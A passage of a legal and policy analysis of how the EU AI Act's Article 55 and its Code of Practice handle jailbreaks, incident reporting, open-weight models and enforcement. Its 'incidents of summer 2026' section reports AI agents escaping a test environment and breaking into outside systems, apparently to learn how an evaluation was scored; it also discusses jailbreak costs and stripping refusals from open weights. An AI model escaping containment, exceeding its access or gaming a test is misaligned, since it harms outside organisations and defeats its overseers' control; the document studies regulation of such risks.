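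The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. This criticism is aimed at the companies, but the Code itself does not always require numbers. Its risk tiers must be measurable, but they may be based on a model's capabilities alone, and providers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework based mainly on the chapter. METR does not believe that its example reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a provider can evidently adopt much of the Code's structure without having adequate safeguards.

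Leaving out a required block rate is defensible, because the rate would depend on which attacks the testers chose, and providers could train their filters to pass that test. But the Code could have defined an attacker for jailbreaks, as it did for theft. Appendix 3.2 only requires evaluators to match the skill of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" when they draw out a model's capabilities, and it gives no budget or team size.

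In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured the robustness of four leading models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models withstood the attacks, while the other two could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use.

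Under the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A provider whose safeguards are much weaker than those its competitors already use would therefore struggle to call them appropriate. This comparison with competitors probably gives "sufficiently robust" its most definite meaning at present, although it helps little if the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate.

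**A scale for individual bypasses.** The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 covers only jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. It scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different targets or tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily attackers could find it.

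The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. The result depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

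The scale could help a provider decide whether a new bypass undermines its Model Report. It does not determine whether the model as a whole is sufficiently robust, because it rates one jailbreak at a time and sets no limit on how many a provider may tolerate. It also omits three of the Code's four specified risks. The industry may yet agree on a common method. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has proposed its own rating system. The Forum's criteria (capability gain, scope and ease of deployment) largely match three of Anthropic's. Neither scale has formal status under the Code.

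### When a provider has to report a bypass

The Code's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents, so a bypass that does not lead to one does not trigger them. Under Measure 9.3, the first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed.

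Suppose attackers break into a hospital's network on 20 February with help they obtained by bypassing a model's safeguards. The model's provider learns of its involvement on 1 March. If the provider uses all the time available, the dates are as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provider learns of the model's involvement, and the five-day period starts |
| 6 March | Initial report |
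| 3 April | First update, four weeks after the initial report |
| 1 May | Second update |
| 10 May | The provider completes its corrective measures, which resolves the incident |
| 9 July | Final report, 60 days after resolution |

If the break-in had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the first report would have been due on 3 March. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

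The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the provider's response. A full analysis of the causes, including any "failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", can follow in later reports, though the chain of events in the initial report would normally reveal the bypass. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks, so the date of resolution depends partly on the provider.

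Suppose a researcher tells the provider about the same bypass on 1 March, before anyone has used it to cause harm. There is no serious incident, so none of these deadlines applies. The bypass may be a near miss if it could have led to a serious incident. The provider then has to take it into account in its risk assessment and decide whether it materially undermines the Model Report. If it does, the provider should update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update. If the provider reasonably concludes that its safety case still stands, the AI Office may never hear of the bypass.

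Much therefore depends on whether researchers can report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they learn about. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Measure 3.5 also partly addresses this concern. Signatories may not retaliate against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. But the measure is written for evaluators who were given access by the signatory, so a researcher who finds a bypass as an ordinary user may not have the same protection.

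## Which models are covered and how the duty is enforced

Article 55 is hardest to apply while a provider is still testing a model, because the article may not apply yet, and after the weights are published, because the provider no longer controls the copies.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run and alter a copy outside the provider's control, as a thief could with stolen weights. Article 55 still applies if the model has systemic risk. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not providers of models with systemic risk.

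Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory has to protect a model's weights against theft and leaks only until it makes them available for download. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one model the public can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Measure 5.1, which requires robust safety mitigations suited to the method of release, has no such end point or exemption.

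This is demanding for an open-weight model because input filters, output filters and staged access all depend on the provider's control of the service. Only safeguards built into the weights remain after publication. A signatory whose model is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests would struggle to justify publishing the weights, since refusals are among the easiest safeguards to train away.

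An alternative is to limit what the model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Restoring the missing knowledge requires suitable training material, which makes it harder than removing a refusal. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than the model it replaced. Much of the skill evidently comes from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful.

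Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A company that has signed the Code can now claim the exemption from Commitment 6 if its own model is less capable than K3.1 Pro, though the comparison will be difficult if each model is better at different things. The exemption exists only in the Code, so Article 55(1)(d) still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, even when stronger models are free to download.

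### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and distributes the result is unlikely to be held responsible. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

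For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore 10²⁵. A modifier who cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of either amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines states that people who fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations.

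The test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. It would have a good case if the modification removed every refusal from a model that can help with biological weapons. But a provider is someone who places a model on the market, which requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who posts an altered copy may not meet that condition. In most cases Article 55 applies only to the original provider, which must anticipate such alterations before it publishes the weights.

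### Models not yet on the market

The date of release also affects coverage. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act will apply only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The position of models that have not reached the market is unclear.

The case for excluding models not yet on the market rests mainly on the definitions in Article 3 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of "general-purpose AI model" any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. Article 3(3) defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the market. Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy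 professionals, cites Articles 3(63) and 2(8) for the view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

Duty (b) in Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development, release or use. Recital 114 calls for evaluation before a model is first placed on the market. Neither provision would make much sense if the duties applied only after release. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that the Code also requires risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development.

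Article 55(1)(b) and the definition in Article 3(63) can be reconciled for models that eventually go on sale. A company that releases a model in December becomes its provider then, and has to show that it assessed the risks of development at the proper time. The AI Office can examine the testing phase after release, which gives the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) a clear purpose.

It does not help with a model that the company never releases or one that causes harm months before release. Recital 114 cannot cover these cases, because a recital cannot override an article.

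However, an unreleased model can still fall under the Act if a company uses it for its own work. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception is a model used for purely internal processes that do not affect anyone's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

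Pistillo uses this recital, among other provisions, to argue more broadly for covering internal use. He reads the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) as protecting only models and systems developed and used solely for that purpose, so a commercial model that also helps with research would not qualify. But he accepts that research and testing before a company starts using a model internally arguably remain outside the Act. The definition of "putting into service" is another obstacle, because it requires supply to a deployer or "own use in the Union". An American company that uses a model only in its American offices does not obviously meet that requirement.

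### The incidents of summer 2026

Two incidents in which models under test entered other organisations' computer systems have made this a practical dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. In the other incident, a recent Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

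Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes that report in detail, including the disagreement over whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but said that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates globally and whose EU customers were affected by the incident.

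Scannell has the stronger textual argument. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, so it helps determine which models have the extra duties, but it does not determine whether a model is on the market. The Commission reportedly compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, which explains why regulators should care about such events but does not show that an escape counts as placing a model on the market.

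The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's servers falls outside it. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose" to gather reliable data. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an accident, and nobody intended these agents to attack outsiders.

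Pistillo also examines Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when an AI system's output "is used in the Union". Commands that an escaped agent runs on a European customer's data might count as output, although it is odd to say that the customer "uses" them. Article 2(1)(c) would also apply the Act's rules for AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models.

The Commission has a stronger position if it focuses on models already on the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide such models, and a company that cannot contain a model during tests may have the same weaknesses in how it protects released ones. If either company later releases a model that escaped, the AI Office can also ask whether the company properly assessed the risks of development beforehand. The research exclusion would not apply to any tested model that was already on the EU market.

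The timing of the incidents also complicates penalties. Both had become public by 31 July 2026, when Commission officials responded to them in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The duties in Article 55 already applied, but the Commission could not impose fines for violations until 2 August. A violation that continued after that date would be easier to punish than one that had already ended.

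### Whether an escape is circumvention

Even if the Act applies, an escaped model is an awkward example of the "circumvention of safety measures" in Recital 115. A sealed test environment is a safety measure in the ordinary sense because it is meant to stop a model from causing harm, and an agent that breaks out has circumvented it. The recital does not require the circumvention to be done by a human, and the Commission seems willing to treat AI as a possible attacker. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said one purpose of the first information requests was to find out how companies stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

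The rest of the sentence is hard to apply here because it concerns "malicious use or attacks". No user misused the OpenAI agents, and learning how a test is scored is not an obviously malicious aim. The agents did attack an outside company, but the recital is about protecting the model and its infrastructure. Similarly, "unauthorised access" in Recital 115 refers to people getting into the provider's systems or its model, so it does not cover the access that Anthropic's model gained to three organisations.

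Duty (b) fits better because it does not depend on malice. Loss of human control is also one of the Code's specified systemic risks, and the European Commission has used similar language about the incidents. According to its *AI scientific panel* page, the panel of independent experts advising the Commission held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about "incidents of loss of control".

The Commission has also raised the matter outside duty (b). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This suggests that the AI Office regards containment as part of cybersecurity too. It can do so without deciding whether an escape is circumvention, because Article 55(1)(d) does not limit the threats that adequate protection must address.

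### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main tools against providers of general-purpose models.

| Tool | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Require the provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers |
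| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require mitigation, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Mitigation requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk |
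| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond to preliminary findings |

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55. The AI Office therefore cannot use that power to demand a better filter if it concludes from a provider's documents that the model's jailbreak protection is too weak. It first has to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It can also open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

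The text sets no such precondition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence before accepting a recall, since it would be strange if the Commission could recall a model more easily than it could ask for a repair. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned these powers on 11 September when asked about the OpenAI incidents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as saying that the Commission could use them "in extreme cases".

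Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Recall means having a system returned, disabled or taken out of service, and withdrawal means keeping it from reaching the market. Recall would achieve little against an open-weight model, because the provider could stop offering the weights but could not retrieve or disable copies that people had already downloaded. The AI Office can therefore act most usefully before an open-weight model is published, but its authority is also most open to challenge at that stage.

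The European Commission can fine a provider without first requesting measures. Its *Article 101* allows fines for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act, which include Article 55. The 3% limit exceeds the fixed limit of EUR 15 million once a company's annual turnover passes EUR 500 million, so the largest providers face a far higher maximum. The Commission must take into account any commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

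A provider also risks a fine if it ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or denies access for an evaluation. This gives the Commission some leverage even when it cannot prove that a safeguard was inadequate. Under *Article 91* of the Act, a request must be necessary to assess the provider's compliance. OpenAI or Anthropic could dispute a question about only an unreleased model, but questions about company-wide security are much harder to resist because they also concern models already on sale.

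### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

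Many of these requests were not about safety. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, while the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Those questions dealt with:

- the cybersecurity of models and the protection of their physical infrastructure;
- how much access outside evaluators receive, and what companies do with outside safety recommendations;
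- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

The third subject is the closest to circumvention by users, because monitoring is one way to detect a jailbreak. Euractiv's account does not mention jailbreaks explicitly, and Virkkunen emphasised theft most. She did not name the recipients in August, but in October, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

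In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, providers will find it harder to detect both jailbreaks and escapes.

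The only steps reported up to late November were requests for information. The Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the Act, and it had not publicly settled whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. An open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

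The letter also called for more capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. The AI Office is small for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU's cybersecurity agency provides some support.

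The AI Office may learn from outsiders some of what it cannot find by itself. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. An employee who knows that a safeguard is weaker than the provider's documents suggest can now tell the Office directly.
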